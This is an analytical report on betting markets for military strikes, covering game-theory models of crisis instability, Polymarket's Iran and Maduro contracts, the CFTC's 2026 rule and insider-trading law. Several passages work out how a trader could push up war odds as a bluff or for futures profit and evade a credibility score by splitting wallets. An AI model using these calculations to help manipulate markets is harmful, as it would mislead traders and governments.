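Maven, made by the software company Palantir, is the American military's best-known AI system for intelligence and targeting. The Pentagon started the project in 2017 to help analysts go through surveillance images and video. Maven now combines data from many sensors to identify objects and assess threats, according to *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* (2026). There is no public evidence that Maven takes in betting odds.

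Palantir also works for Polymarket, but their agreement concerns sport. Palantir's software looks for manipulation, insider trading and banned users in sports markets, according to The Block's *Polymarket taps Peter Thiel-backed Palantir to develop sports betting AI monitoring tool* (2026).

For military use, Peter Burns of the Irregular Warfare Initiative suggests that analysts watch the amount of money in a contract as well as its price. In his example, a 15% chance of unrest means little if people have bet $5,000 on it, but if they have bet $15 million, somebody with money probably thinks he knows something. A program could easily track both, but doing so may not help much, because heavily traded contracts on conflicts have not given earlier warning than others.

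The lack of public evidence is only a weak reason to think that no agency uses the odds automatically. Armed forces rarely publish what data their software uses, and a Pentagon spokesperson told Gillison that the department does not comment on intelligence matters. An agency also would not need a special system to take in the odds. World Monitor is free, and its developer recommends running the language model on the user's own computer for sensitive government work. An analyst who did that could be reading forecasts that include Polymarket prices even if nobody had decided that the agency should rely on them.

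## How a public price could make a crisis worse or calmer

A government that learned of a coming attack from a betting site could hide its leaders, scatter its forces, offer a concession or strike first. It might do the same in response to a false warning. Some of these reactions make war less likely and others make it more likely, and theorists of war explained much of the difference long before Polymarket existed.

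### The fear of being struck first

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980; first published 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagines going downstairs with a gun to investigate a noise and meeting a burglar who also has a gun. Both men would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to shoot, and each knows that the other has the same fear. Two states that both want peace can be in this position if a surprise attack gives a large advantage. Strategists use the term crisis instability for a situation in which each side gains by striking first.

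Schelling turned the story into a game. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth *h*, suffering one is worth −*h*, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. Each side also has some probability *p* of attacking when it should not, through irrationality or a mistake. If the other side will hold back unless that happens, the two choices are worth:

waiting = (1 − *p*) − *p* × *h*
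attacking = (1 − *p*) × *h*

Waiting is better as long as *p* is less than 1 − *h*. Suppose *h* is 0.5 and each side thinks the other has a 20% chance of attacking by mistake. Waiting is then worth 0.7 and attacking 0.4, so both wait. If both sides calculate perfectly, each also knows that the other has reached the same conclusion, so neither has a reason to raise its estimate above 20%. A market price that raised both estimates from 5% to 20% would leave both sides waiting, while one that raised them from 45% to 55% would make both attack.

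A spiral can occur only if people become more likely to attack as they become more frightened. Schelling's realistic example was a warning system, which can mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber. Officers who fear an attack will accept weaker evidence before they launch, so they miss fewer bombers but react to more seagulls. The other side sees that an accidental attack has become more likely and lowers its own standard of evidence.

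A public price can frighten both sides at the same moment, and the added risk depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other. Suppose each side's chance of attacking by mistake is 1% plus half of the other side's chance. Both chances are then 2%, because 1 plus half of 2 is 2. If each side instead adds nine tenths of the other's chance, both are 10%. A rumour that added one percentage point to each side's starting 1% would raise both chances by 2 points in the first case and 10 in the second.

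### Secrets, bluffs and coin tosses

War destroys things that the winner could have had intact, so there is nearly always a deal that both sides would prefer. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives the example of two states dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is worth $30 on average to each state, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

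Rational leaders can miss such a deal because each government has private information about its strength and willingness to fight, and a reason to misrepresent it. Threats are easy to make, so they reveal little. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg," and such warnings had little effect in Berlin. A convincing signal has to be one that a bluffer would be unwilling to send, such as mobilising an army. Fearon adds that such signals can themselves increase the risk of war.

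An advantage to striking first narrows the range of possible deals. If the attacker wins 60% of the time, attacking is worth $40 to either side, and only splits between $40 and $60 will keep the peace. If the attacker wins more than 70% of the time, no split will keep the peace. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, reads Fearon as saying that first-strike advantages usually shrink the range of deals without removing it.

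Erik Gartzke concludes that wars begin because of things that neither the participants nor researchers can observe beforehand, since governments could settle if they saw the causes in advance. He compares explaining a single war to explaining why a coin landed heads. He expects researchers to become good at predicting crises, but to do little better than chance at predicting which crises become wars.

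Polymarket prices are somewhat better than that at predicting whether an event will happen, but the events Fan and colleagues studied include ceasefires and diplomatic moves, which may be easier to predict than wars.

Gartzke's argument also applies less well to an insider's bet. An officer with orders to attack tonight already knows what his government has decided, so he does not need to infer a war from its causes. His bet can reveal that secret to the enemy before any diplomat can exaggerate or soften it.

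### Acting on a warning

Whether a warning justifies an attack depends on how likely it is to be right. Let *p* be the chance that the enemy is really about to attack, *B* the benefit of striking first instead of waiting if it is, and *C* the cost of a needless war if it is not. Striking first pays on average only if:

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *B* ÷ *C* > (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

Schelling gives an equivalent rule in a footnote. The table applies it to the precision of warnings in Fan and colleagues' data and to two prices from the Iran contracts, taken at face value:

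| Warning | *p* | *B* ÷ *C* must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Single contract at 50 cents or more | 24.1% | 3.1 |
| Whole ladder at 50% or more | 44.5% | 1.2 |
| Strike by 31 January, two weeks before the deadline | 78% | 0.3 |
| Strike by 28 February, one day before the attack | 7% | 13.3 |

For a first strike to be worthwhile, a government that relied on a single contract would need to gain more than three times as much from a justified strike as it would lose from a needless war, and few governments could. Iran had no prospect of destroying the American forces that gathered around it in February 2026, so *B*, its gain from a justified first strike, was small. That gain is largest between rivals who can each destroy much of the other's arsenal on the ground.

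Taking the January price of 78% literally would have been dangerous. At those odds, striking first would look worthwhile even if the benefit of pre-empting a real attack were less than a third as large as the harm of starting a needless war, but the United States did not attack that month.

The two precision figures cover every kind of geopolitical event, from phone calls to ceasefires, in the seven days after a warning. Warnings of strikes alone could be more or less reliable.

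A government would also combine the price with its own intelligence. In Fan and colleagues' data, the single contract gave a warning on 43.5% of days in the week before an event and on about 5.6% of other days, a ratio of nearly eight to one. If that ratio held for attacks, a warning should lead a government to raise its estimate of the risk for the coming week from 1% to about 7%, or from 10% to about 46%. These increases are too large if the government's analysts had already used the same evidence as the traders, because that evidence would be counted twice. Double counting can also mislead AI systems.

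A low price should change a government's estimate far less than a high one. The same figures imply that a government that puts the chance of an attack at 10% should lower it only to about 6% if the contract stays below 50 cents. A government that relaxed because the odds were low, as they were the day before the attack on Iran, would be giving weak evidence too much weight.

Dispersing aircraft or moving commanders for a night is a minor disruption compared with losing them, so even an unreliable warning can justify it. These precautions are much safer than a first strike, but other governments may misread them. As Walberg points out, governments also move forces and evacuate embassies to show that they are serious about fighting. If one side evacuated an embassy because of a false alarm on Polymarket, the other might conclude that bombing was about to start. It could then disperse its missiles,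 which may look like preparation for a launch in satellite images.

### Buying the price up as a bluff

Walberg describes a scenario in which an anonymous trader spends millions of dollars on contracts for an Israeli strike and the odds jump from 25% to 60%. The press reports that markets expect war. Iranian intelligence cannot tell whether the buyer knows a secret or is pretending to. Walberg suggests that a $3 million bet could have some of the psychological effect of sending a carrier strike group, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

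The bet could be even cheaper. If the price rises by one cent for every 100,000 shares, roughly as it did before the raid on Caracas, a government could push it from 25 to 60 cents by buying 3.5 million shares for about $1.5 million. It would collect $3.5 million if it then attacked, and lose most of its stake if it was bluffing.

The bet therefore costs a bluffer more than it costs a government that means to attack, which is the kind of difference Fearon says a signal needs. But $1.5 million would deter no state from bluffing, so a careful opponent should not find the bet convincing.

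The bluff works only while people believe that insiders usually cause such price jumps, and each bluff weakens that belief. Suppose the price jumps before 40% of real attacks and in 5% of quiet weeks. A government that puts the risk of attack at 10% should raise its estimate to 47% after a jump. If bluffers cause enough false jumps that the price jumps in 20% of quiet weeks, the same jump should raise the estimate only to 18%.

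It is also unclear what a government would gain from such a bluff. An anonymous bet comes with no demand, so the target does not know what concession would satisfy the buyer. A frightened target might attack first, or hide the forces the bluffer hopes to destroy later. The bluff makes most sense as support for an open threat, because the target then knows what the other side wants.

An investor might push up the odds for a simpler reason, to profit in another market. In 2002 and 2003, the price of oil rose by about a dollar a barrel when the odds that Saddam Hussein would fall rose by ten points. If the higher odds had caused the higher oil price, someone with futures on 6 million barrels could have bet $1.5 million to raise the odds by 35 points and made $21 million on the futures. But the two prices probably moved together because both groups of traders read the same news. Oil traders might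 ignore a jump in the odds that had no apparent cause.

Walberg also fears a "commitment trap", in which a leader attacks because people expect it and holding back would look weak. Fearon's account suggests that this pressure is limited, because leaders lose political standing at home when their own announcements prove false, and an anonymous bet is not a leader's announcement. The pressure would be greater on a president who had already threatened to attack, since high odds would be evidence that people believed him. Even so, the United States let the 31 January deadline pass without attacking after the price had reached 78 cents. It attacked four weeks later, but no evidence links that decision to the odds.

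### When everyone watches the same number

A price might affect a crisis even if no bettor had secret information. In *Price as Focal Point*, Nechepurenko argues that a public probability lets people coordinate. Many officials, editors and investors may privately suspect that war is close. Once a website shows a 60% chance, each knows that the others have seen the same figure and can guess how they will act. An airline might then cancel flights because it expects its insurer and rivals to lose confidence, and each cancellation would make the crisis look more serious.

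The effect could also work through the armed forces. Suppose that each rise in the price leads the target to make military preparations, and that traders who see them push the price up by a further half of that rise. A first rise of 10 points would lead to further rises of 5, 2.5 and so on, bringing the total towards 20, although neither government had decided to attack.

Nechepurenko expects a price to influence behaviour when its movement lasts, when outsiders trust the market and when no other source offers a competing figure. He combines some of these conditions in a credibility score:

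score = persistence × one-sidedness × breadth

Persistence compares price changes over half an hour with those over five minutes, and is above 1 if the price keeps moving in the same direction. One-sidedness is the gap between purchases and sales as a share of all trading. Breadth is 1 minus the sum of the squares of each trader's share of total holdings, so it is close to 1 if many people hold similar amounts.

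He calculated the score for two price rises in Polymarket's contract on Donald Trump winning the 2024 election. The price rose by about 11 cents after Trump's June debate with Joe Biden, but four hours later it was only 2 cents above its starting point, giving a score of about 0.15. After the attempt to assassinate Trump in July, the price rose by about the same amount and stayed there, giving a score of about 0.68. These are rough estimates, because he had no direct data on breadth and assumed it was the same for both events.

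The score would do little to expose a bluff about war. A buyer could raise breadth from 0 to 0.9 by dividing his position equally among ten wallets instead of holding it in one. If he also kept buying for a few hours to make the price movement last, his bluff would be rated as credible.

The best evidence for this kind of influence comes from finance. In April 2024, after a report showed higher inflation than expected, the implied probability of a US interest-rate cut in June fell from about 50% to 19.4% in a day. Investors used such figures to adjust their positions. In politics, the odds that Biden would withdraw from the election rose from about 19% to 50% within a day of the debate. But donors and party officials had also watched the debate, so nobody can tell how much the odds influenced them.

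Nechepurenko thinks the feedback is harder to measure for war and considers the size of the whole effect an open question. Strike contracts meet some of his conditions, though. According to *Revenge of the Experts*, an article from IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, people increasingly look first to betting and forecasting platforms to find out whether a conflict will turn violent. Kalshi listed few contracts on Iran, so Polymarket's figure had little competition. But by the figures Nechepurenko cites, Polymarket was the least accurate of three platforms in the 2024 election despite being the most prominent. Its accuracy was 67%, compared with 78% for Kalshi and 93% for the much smaller PredictIt.

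A public price could also affect a crisis through bond investors. In *Wars, threats, and the sovereign bond market*, Federle, Greenwood and colleagues (2026) used more than 300,000 monthly bond prices since 1822 and found that military threats lower the price of the threatened state's bonds but not those of the state making the threat. Lower bond prices raise a government's borrowing costs. If investors came to treat strike odds as a threat, a government could hurt a rival's finances by buying shares on Polymarket to raise those odds. Federle and colleagues studied real threats, so their results do not show that investors react to betting odds.

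A widely shared expectation of a strike can also prevent it. High odds could lead the target to offer a concession, or allies to restrain the attacker. Nechepurenko accepts that the same price could make a strike more or less likely, and that historical data rarely show which effect was stronger.

### How openness could prevent an attack

Surprise is what makes Schelling's game dangerous, so both sides can benefit when it becomes harder to achieve. If each side's attack surprises the other with probability *Q*, both can afford to wait as long as:

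*p* < 1 − *Q* × *h*

Suppose that *h* is again 0.5 and that one side has a 60% chance of attacking by mistake. When surprise is certain (*Q* = 100%), the limit is 50%, so the other side strikes first. If *Q* falls to 70%, the limit rises to 65% and both sides wait. Schelling concluded that a state may gain by paying to improve its enemy's alert system. He compared the two states to business partners who distrust each other and keep separate padlocks on their vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

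A market that leaked military secrets could have a similar effect. Planners who feared that their own soldiers' bets would reveal the date of an attack would count less on surprise and might be less willing to attack. A leak could also help the two sides reach a deal. If bets convinced the target that the other government had decided to attack, the target might offer a concession that it would have refused if merely threatened.

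The timing of the suspicious trades weakens this case. Much of the money bet before the raid on Caracas and the attack on Iran came in the last few hours. By then it was too late to negotiate, but a target that trusted the signal could still have launched its missiles before losing them. A warning weeks earlier would leave time for a deal, but traders put the chance of an American strike on Iran in 2026 at 75% a week before the attack, and the two governments still did not reach a deal that prevented it.

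Governments can also reduce the danger by talking. Schelling noted that if the householder and the burglar could confirm that neither wanted to shoot, neither would have a reason to cheat. In a 1960 essay, Schelling (2005) called for military collaboration with potential enemies to make war less likely. For example, two governments could use a hotline to ask each other about a sudden rise in the odds. That would help if both wanted to avoid war. If one was planning an attack, it would deny this, and Fearon's argument about announcements that are easy to fake would apply.

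Polymarket says its war contracts help civilians. In a notice quoted in an article on the website of Interactive Brokers, a brokerage, the company says that people affected by attacks had dozens of questions, which markets could answer "in ways TV news and X could not." The Iran contracts only partly support this claim. A family in Tehran that used them to decide when to leave might have gone in mid-January, when no attack came, and returned by late February. The contracts with later deadlines would have been more useful for deciding whether to store medicine or move an elderly relative, because they showed that traders thought an attack was likely at some point in the year.

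### Whether investors saw earlier wars coming

Bond markets offer a much longer record than event markets. Chadefaux's *Market anticipations of conflict onsets* (2017) covers conflicts from 1816 to 2007 and found that investors tended to underestimate the risk of war. Investors did not get better at judging that risk over the period, even though information travelled much faster by the end of it.

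Kapstein, Rexer and Rivera-Triviño (2023), in *Pricing Conflict Risk*, question whether a swing in prices after violence breaks out proves that investors had misjudged the risk. If a war has a 10% chance of happening and then happens, even a perfectly priced bond will fall sharply. Repeated falls suggest bad forecasting only if wars happen more often than prices implied.

Chadefaux also suggests that wars may be less likely when people predict them. Suppose 100 crises are heading for war, investors foresee 50 of them, and the warnings help governments defuse 40 of those. Investors would then have foreseen only 10 of the 60 wars that followed. A historian who looked only at wars would conclude that investors had missed five out of six, although they had foreseen half of the 100 crises. The same bias could make Polymarket's record on strikes look worse than it is.

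Scandinavian governments did not act in time on market signs that the Second World War was coming. *Using Markets to Measure Pre-War Threat Assessments* (2006) uses bond yields from the period to show that investors perceived sharp increases in the risk of war around major events. This challenges historians' long-held view that few people in the Nordic countries saw the war coming, which might excuse governments that mobilised too late. A market price does not help a government that fails to notice it or has political reasons not to act.

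### Whether a government has acted on the odds

No government is known to have acted on the odds in a crisis, but officials have begun to worry about the bets. In October 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, warned that hostile intelligence services can track the bets of American military personnel to anticipate movements, targets and timing, as Stassis (2026) reports in *Pentagon cautions personnel against betting using insider information*. His warning is not evidence that any of these services has used a bet to foresee an operation.

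The odds were easy to find in Iran before the attack. *Millions wagered on Polymarket over possible US strikes on Iran* (2026), an article from Iran International, a London-based Persian-language news channel, described the betting on 1 February. The Tehran bureau of bne IntelliNews reported the low odds for each day of the last week. Iranian officials could hardly have missed the odds, but this coverage doesn't show whether they gave them any weight.

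If Iran put its forces on alert during the alarm of mid-January, when the price was high and the press was already treating a bet as a possible leak, it would be hard to attribute that to Polymarket. IBTimes UK described protests in Iran's major cities and military warnings of severe retaliation at the same time, which were reason enough for an alert. To isolate the effect of the odds, a researcher would need a sudden price jump unrelated to the news, such as one caused by a trader's mistake or an exposed manipulation, and a record of what the target did in the following hours.

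## Rules on which war contracts may be offered

US law lets the CFTC block war contracts from American exchanges but does not ban them outright. On 4 December 2026 the agency approved a rule on how it will use this power. The agency expects to reject nearly every contract on a military attack. An exchange can still offer such a contract while the agency reviews it, and the rule does not apply to the offshore platform used by most people who bet on the war with Iran.

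### The Special Rule of 2010

Until 2000, an American exchange needed the CFTC's approval for each new futures contract and had to show that the contract was not contrary to the public interest. Since then, Congress has let exchanges open trading in a contract on the next business day after they certify to the CFTC that it complies with the law.

Congress added an exception, the Special Rule, in 2010 as part of the Dodd-Frank Act, its overhaul of financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. The rule covers contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or activity unlawful under federal or state law. The CFTC "may determine" that such contracts are contrary to the public interest, according to the text reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*. If it does, no registered exchange may list them.

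Congress left little record of what it meant by the provision. The only discussion was a short Senate floor exchange in July 2010 between Dianne Feinstein and the provision's author, Blanche Lincoln. Lincoln wanted to prevent markets that would let citizens "profit from devastating events." They agreed that the provision would also authorise the CFTC to stop trading on events such as terrorism and war.

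### Regulation 40.11 and its first cases

The CFTC put the Special Rule into effect in 2011 with Regulation 40.11, which was stricter than the statute. An exchange "shall not" list a contract that "involves, relates to, or references" war or any of the other listed activities. The agency did not define war, and the regulation did not mention a public-interest finding. According to the law firm Cahill, nearly every attempt to apply the rule has led to a dispute.

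In 2012 the CFTC blocked the exchange Nadex from offering contracts on elections. Another exchange, ErisX, withdrew its contracts on American football games in 2021, a day before the agency's deadline for a decision. In 2023 the CFTC blocked Kalshi's contracts on which party would control Congress. Kalshi sued, and Judge Jia Cobb ruled in its favour in September 2024.

Cobb's decision affects war contracts because of how she read the word "involve". The CFTC had argued that betting on an election is itself gambling, so the contract involved gaming. Cobb held that "involve" refers to the event people are trading on, and an election is not a game. The CFTC dropped its appeal in 2025 and now agrees with her. It points out that nobody wages war by buying a contract, so Congress would have had no reason to include war in the list if only the act of trading counted.

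The agency has never issued an order against a war contract, but a 2025 staff letter allows the small research market PredictIt to operate only if it sticks to economic indicators and political questions "not involving war, terrorism, or assassination."

In May 2024 the CFTC proposed to end the uncertainty by declaring every contract on the listed activities contrary to the public interest. *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026), an article for investors, calls this a blanket ban. A new chairman, Michael Selig, withdrew the proposal on 4 February 2026, a month after the raid on Caracas and 24 days before the attack on Iran. The agency attributed the withdrawal to growing litigation with states over its authority.

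On 12 March, less than two weeks after the attack, CFTC staff reminded exchanges that the agency could still block contracts on war, according to *Game Plan or Game Changer*, an analysis by the law firm Katten. The agency also asked the public how it should regulate event markets and received about 3,500 comments. It published a new proposal in June.

### What counts as war

The CFTC's June proposal, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), sets out three questions: whether the contract is about an event, whether it involves one of the listed activities and, if so, whether it is contrary to the public interest. A contract involves an activity only if something that happens within that activity determines how the contract settles.

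The CFTC defines war broadly, as belligerent military activity and violent activity by organised groups. The definition includes undeclared wars, civil wars and the actions of militias. It also includes a single strike, because it may not be clear when an exchange lists a contract whether the strike will start a campaign. It excludes routine deployments, training and disaster relief.

The agency gives worked examples, which include these:

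| What settles the contract | Does it fall under the Special Rule? |
|---|---|
| Russia hits a target in Kyiv with a missile or drone | Yes, war |
| China takes naval or amphibious military action against Taiwan | Yes, war |
| Iran starts an armed conflict in the Strait of Hormuz | Yes, war |
| A stated volume of crude oil passes through the strait | No |
| Brent crude, the international benchmark for oil, closes above $120 a barrel | No |
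| Maduro is out of office by a certain date, for any reason | Yes, assassination |
| Maduro loses an election | No |
| Iran's uranium enrichment plants still work on a certain date | Yes, war |
| Iran demolishes an enrichment plant under a diplomatic deal | No |

The Maduro and enrichment examples would stop exchanges from avoiding the rule by asking a neutral question that an attack would also settle. The CFTC would treat such a contract as involving war or assassination unless its terms exclude settlement by those means. A contract on Maduro's departure would be acceptable if it paid only for electoral defeat, resignation, constitutional removal, a negotiated exit or natural death.

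Kalshi's contract on Khamenei shows how hard it can be to exclude a killing. It settled at the last price before his death, but a killing could still end the contract and fix the payment. Someone who knew of the planned attack could have bought Yes shares and profited if other traders had pushed up the price before he died. Under the CFTC's safer wording, a contract would pay nothing for a killing, but the exchange would have to decide whether a leader's death was natural, and his government might have reason to lie about that.

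Ceasefire contracts are harder to classify. A contract that pays when two governments sign an agreement seems to depend on diplomacy, but one that pays if neither side attacks for a week depends on military activity, so it probably involves war.

A person with secret knowledge of an attack could still trade contracts like those in the oil examples. War in the Gulf could raise the price of Brent or stop tankers from using the strait, and contracts on either would remain outside the Special Rule. For a soldier with a small sum to invest, they would be a worse bet than a contract on the attack itself. They are also less closely tied to the time and place of an attack, so their prices are less likely to reveal it. Airlines and shipping companies could use them to insure against the effects of a war.

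### Why the CFTC expects to reject war contracts

For any contract on a listed activity, the CFTC would consider whether people could use it to hedge a business risk or learn something useful from its price. It would also consider the risks of manipulation, leaks and unclear settlement, and whether the exchange could police trading. No single factor would be decisive. After adding considerations specific to terrorism, assassination and war, the agency concluded in June that all such contracts were "highly likely" to be against the public interest.

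The best-supported reason for restricting war contracts is the danger of leaks. A contract on the timing of a secret operation could tempt people with security clearances to trade, and foreign intelligence services could approach them for information worth betting on. The CFTC cites the charges against Van Dyke as an example. The agency would give an exchange some credit for keeping likely insiders out and checking its customers' identities.

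Another concern is that prices could distract police and armed forces. The CFTC imagines attackers who buy No shares to make their own attack look unlikely. This is possible but expensive in a busy market, and there is no known case of it.

The agency also fears that people might commit violence to collect a payout, a danger Hanson considered rare. No bet is known to have caused a military attack.

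The CFTC's point about settlement is better supported by evidence. Reliable facts are scarce during fighting, so traders may disagree about whether an event took place. The dispute over the Iran ceasefire contracts and the threats against the reporter Emanuel Fabian both arose from such uncertainty.

Another argument concerns people who learn of a plot without taking part in it. If a private terrorism expert discovers plans to kill a public figure, the CFTC wants the expert to call the authorities, not buy shares. The police cannot learn from a market price who is planning the murder or how the expert found out, and the plotters might see from the price that somebody knows.

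The agency's argument that war contracts provide little information is weaker. It reasons that people who know about an attack cannot legally trade, so the price reflects only outsiders' guesses. But outsiders correctly judged from public signs that an attack on Iran was likely. The argument is stronger for the timing of attacks, which prices have predicted poorly.

This argument is also in some tension with the fear of leaks. If insiders obey the law, the price contains no secrets, but if they break it, the price may become more informative and more dangerous. Both problems can exist at once, because an insider can profit from a secret with a few purchases that hardly move the price. But the CFTC cannot consistently assume that insiders will stay out when it assesses the price's value and that they will trade when it assesses the risk.

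### The final rule and its timetable

The CFTC approved the final rule on 4 December 2026 (release 9334-26). The rule amends Regulation 40.11 and adds an appendix on how the agency will judge contracts, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). It will take effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, so it cannot apply before February 2027.

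As Gayed explains, a contract still falls under the Special Rule only if an event within a listed activity determines its settlement. But the wording on war has changed. According to EconoTimes, the agency now expects to find contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war contrary to the public interest in "the overwhelming majority of cases." That sounds at least as strict as the earlier "highly likely", but it may cover fewer contracts. For example, "Maduro out of office" might not settle "directly" on war, because an attack is only one way he could lose office.

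The CFTC must start a review within 10 days of a contract's listing, and the review can last 90 days, or longer if the exchange agrees. The exchange can reply twice during the review. The table applies these steps to Polymarket's contract on whether Maduro would lose power by 31 January, as if a registered American exchange had opened it on the day Polymarket did, 11 December 2025, and the CFTC had begun its review at once.

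| Day of the review | Step | Date for the Maduro contract |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | CFTC staff send their written concerns | 26 December |
| 30 | Exchange may reply and offer changes | 10 January |
| 60 | Staff may recommend a decision | 9 February |
| 70 | Exchange may respond to the recommendation | 19 February |
| 90 | Commissioners may issue an order | 11 March |

US forces captured Maduro on 3 January, a week before the exchange's first reply would have been due. The contract would have paid out more than two months before the deadline for an order.

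On this timetable, the strike contracts that tempt insiders most, those with the nearest deadlines, will usually expire before the agency can act. Its reviews would mostly affect contracts with distant deadlines.

Under both the old regulation and the new one, the CFTC can ask an exchange to suspend trading in a contract during a review but cannot require it to. The agency conceded in June that people would sometimes trade contracts it later found contrary to the public interest, and called this "the inevitable result of the statutory structure." If the agency banned a contract, the exchange would have to close out traders' positions.

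The CFTC has a few ways to act faster. It can suspend a listing if it begins proceedings against an exchange for falsely certifying a contract, for example one that is easy to manipulate. It can also review similar contracts together, so that one order could cover a series with different deadlines. Most exchanges may also prefer not to list a contract that the agency has already said it will almost certainly reject, since they would pay for the legal work and then lose the market.

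The 2011 regulation required the CFTC to approve or reject a contract by the end of its review. Under the new rule, the CFTC can let the 90-day review end without an order, and the contract may stay on the exchange. A leadership that favoured war contracts could therefore allow them without having to defend that decision.

### Objections from both sides

Many critics wanted a complete ban. Eight senators, including Jeff Merkley, wrote to the CFTC in April 2026 that it already had the power to prohibit all contracts on war, military action and terrorism, as well as elections and sport. The Pechanga Band of Indians argued that Congress had already banned contracts on the listed activities and that the agency should leave Regulation 40.11 unchanged.

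The tribe's reading is hard to reconcile with the words "may determine", which give the agency a choice. The senators' position is stronger. The Special Rule refers to "agreements, contracts, or transactions" in the plural, so the CFTC could arguably make one decision about all contracts on military strikes, as it proposed to do in 2024. The agency now argues that another phrase, "in connection with the listing", requires it to wait until an exchange submits a contract. That phrase does not clearly prevent it from deciding in advance about a kind of contract that exchanges are bound to submit. Congress could settle the question by replacing "may determine" with a prohibition.

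Shaw (2026), in *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets*, accuses industry-friendly regulators of misapplying the law and creating red tape for themselves. For war contracts, the timetable supports this complaint. The CFTC defends its procedure by arguing that a ban wipes out an exchange's investment and harms traders who relied on the contract, so the exchange deserves a full hearing. That is a reasonable argument for keeping a weather contract open during the hearing, but a weaker one for a contract on next week's air raid.

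The industry objected that the old regulation was too strict. The trading firm Susquehanna asked the CFTC to remove the words "shall not" and avoid blanket bans. The Coalition for Prediction Markets argued that an automatic prohibition went beyond what Congress had authorised. Both got most of the procedural changes they asked for, but these changes do little to help exchanges offer war contracts because the agency has a presumption against them.

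Some commenters defended the markets to the CFTC for the information they provide. One, Daniel Cavero, argued that event contracts combine what many people know into a single probability that businesses can use, even if nobody trades the contracts as insurance. This argument is reasonable for a contract on whether two countries will be at war within a year, since the answer could help a company decide where to build a factory, but it is much weaker for a contract on whether bombs will fall on Saturday. The CFTC classes both as war, but its factors would let it treat them differently, and a long-term contract may be the most likely exception to its presumption.

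Lincoln, now out of the Senate, took a position between the two camps. She wrote to the agency in April that it should allow contracts that help people manage real economic risks. But she listed contracts that refer directly to military operations among those that "genuinely should be prohibited", along with contracts on acts of terrorism and the assassination of named people.

State governments object more broadly that event contracts are gambling and that they have the right to regulate them. The dispute is mainly about sport. According to Gayed, contracts on sport brought in about $6 billion in December 2025. The CFTC claims exclusive authority over registered exchanges and has taken part in litigation across more than a dozen states. DeFi Rate's *CFTC Prediction Markets Rule Defines Gaming* reports that the CFTC's side has won preliminary injunctions in the Third Circuit, a federal appeals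 region, and that another appeals court heard arguments in April. The June proposal did not resolve the dispute.

The outcome would also affect war contracts. If the states win, some could use their gambling laws to stop exchanges from offering their residents bets on a strike, without waiting for a federal review. If the CFTC wins, its own review will be the main barrier to such bets on registered exchanges.

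### Offshore platforms

The Special Rule bars contracts only from trading "on or through a registered entity", meaning an exchange or clearing house registered with the CFTC. Polymarket's offshore platform is not registered, so an order under the new rule would not remove its contracts. KPMG's *Prediction Markets CFTC Proposal on Public Interest Determinations* (2026) reports that future CFTC rules may cover blockchain-based markets and similar contracts that trade outside registered exchanges.

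Other parts of US law already apply to some offshore trading. Anyone who offers swaps to the American public must do so through a registered exchange. Even if the jury in Van Dyke's trial decides that Polymarket's contracts on Maduro were swaps, people could still hide their location to reach a foreign site.

One reason the CFTC gives against banning a contract is that, if many people want to trade it, a ban may send them to offshore platforms with less supervision, where the agency cannot see who is trading. Registered exchanges, by contrast, will have to collect data on traders' identities from 29 January 2027 (Tupikova 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*).

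A ban on war contracts at registered exchanges would push few existing bettors abroad, because most of the trading was already offshore before the new rule. It would mainly prevent the growth of a domestic market where ordinary Americans could bet on a strike through an account they already use to bet on sports.

Van Dyke's case shows the limits of a domestic ban. He allegedly turned to Polymarket only after failing to open an account at a regulated American exchange. Under the June examples, the Special Rule would have covered a contract on Maduro leaving office for any reason. If the agency had already removed such contracts from American exchanges, he could still have made the same bet offshore.

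## Rules on who may trade, and how they are enforced

US authorities use laws against trading on confidential information to punish soldiers who bet offshore. Congress did not write those laws for bets on military raids, and Gannon Van Dyke's trial will test whether a jury applies them to such bets. Armed forces can also tell their members not to bet, and platforms can watch for those who do.

### When trading on a secret is illegal

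US commodities law allows people to trade on information that other traders lack, unless they stole it or owe someone a duty to keep it confidential. A farmer who knows that his crop has failed may buy wheat futures before anyone else finds out, and futures markets exist partly for people like him. Somebody who sees tanker aircraft leave a base and bets on a strike does not break an insider-trading rule.

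A law that Congress passed in 2010 forbids government employees to trade futures, options or swaps on the government's secrets, and it applies equally to outsiders who get hold of them, according to Sidley's *The First Prediction Market Insider Trading Case* (2026). Lawyers call this the "Eddie Murphy Rule", after a star of *Trading Places*, a film about commodity traders and a stolen government report. A 2012 law extended the rule to members of Congress and their staff. The CFTC first brought a case under the rule when it sued Van Dyke, Axios' *U.S. soldier arrested for allegedly betting on Maduro raid* reports.

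The table sets out the five criminal charges, using the account of the indictment in Debevoise's *Polymarket Insider Trading Charges Illustrate DOJ and CFTC Prediction Markets Enforcement Strategy* (2026):

| Charge | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Use of confidential government information for personal gain | He learned something nonpublic through his government job that could affect the price of a swap, and he used it to trade swaps | 10 years |
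| Theft of nonpublic government information | He misappropriated an agency's information, knew it was not public or recklessly ignored that, and used it to trade swaps | 10 years |
| Commodities fraud | He used important nonpublic information to trade swaps, in breach of a duty | 10 years |
| Wire fraud | He carried out a scheme to obtain money or property by fraud | 20 years |
| Unlawful monetary transaction | He moved more than $10,000 that came from the wire fraud | 10 years |

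Some of these elements look easy to prove. Van Dyke allegedly helped plan the raid, so he would have known about it through his job. The information could clearly affect the price, because the contract on Maduro's fall jumped when Trump announced the capture. Proving that he used the secret is harder, since his lawyers suggest that public information was enough to explain the trades.

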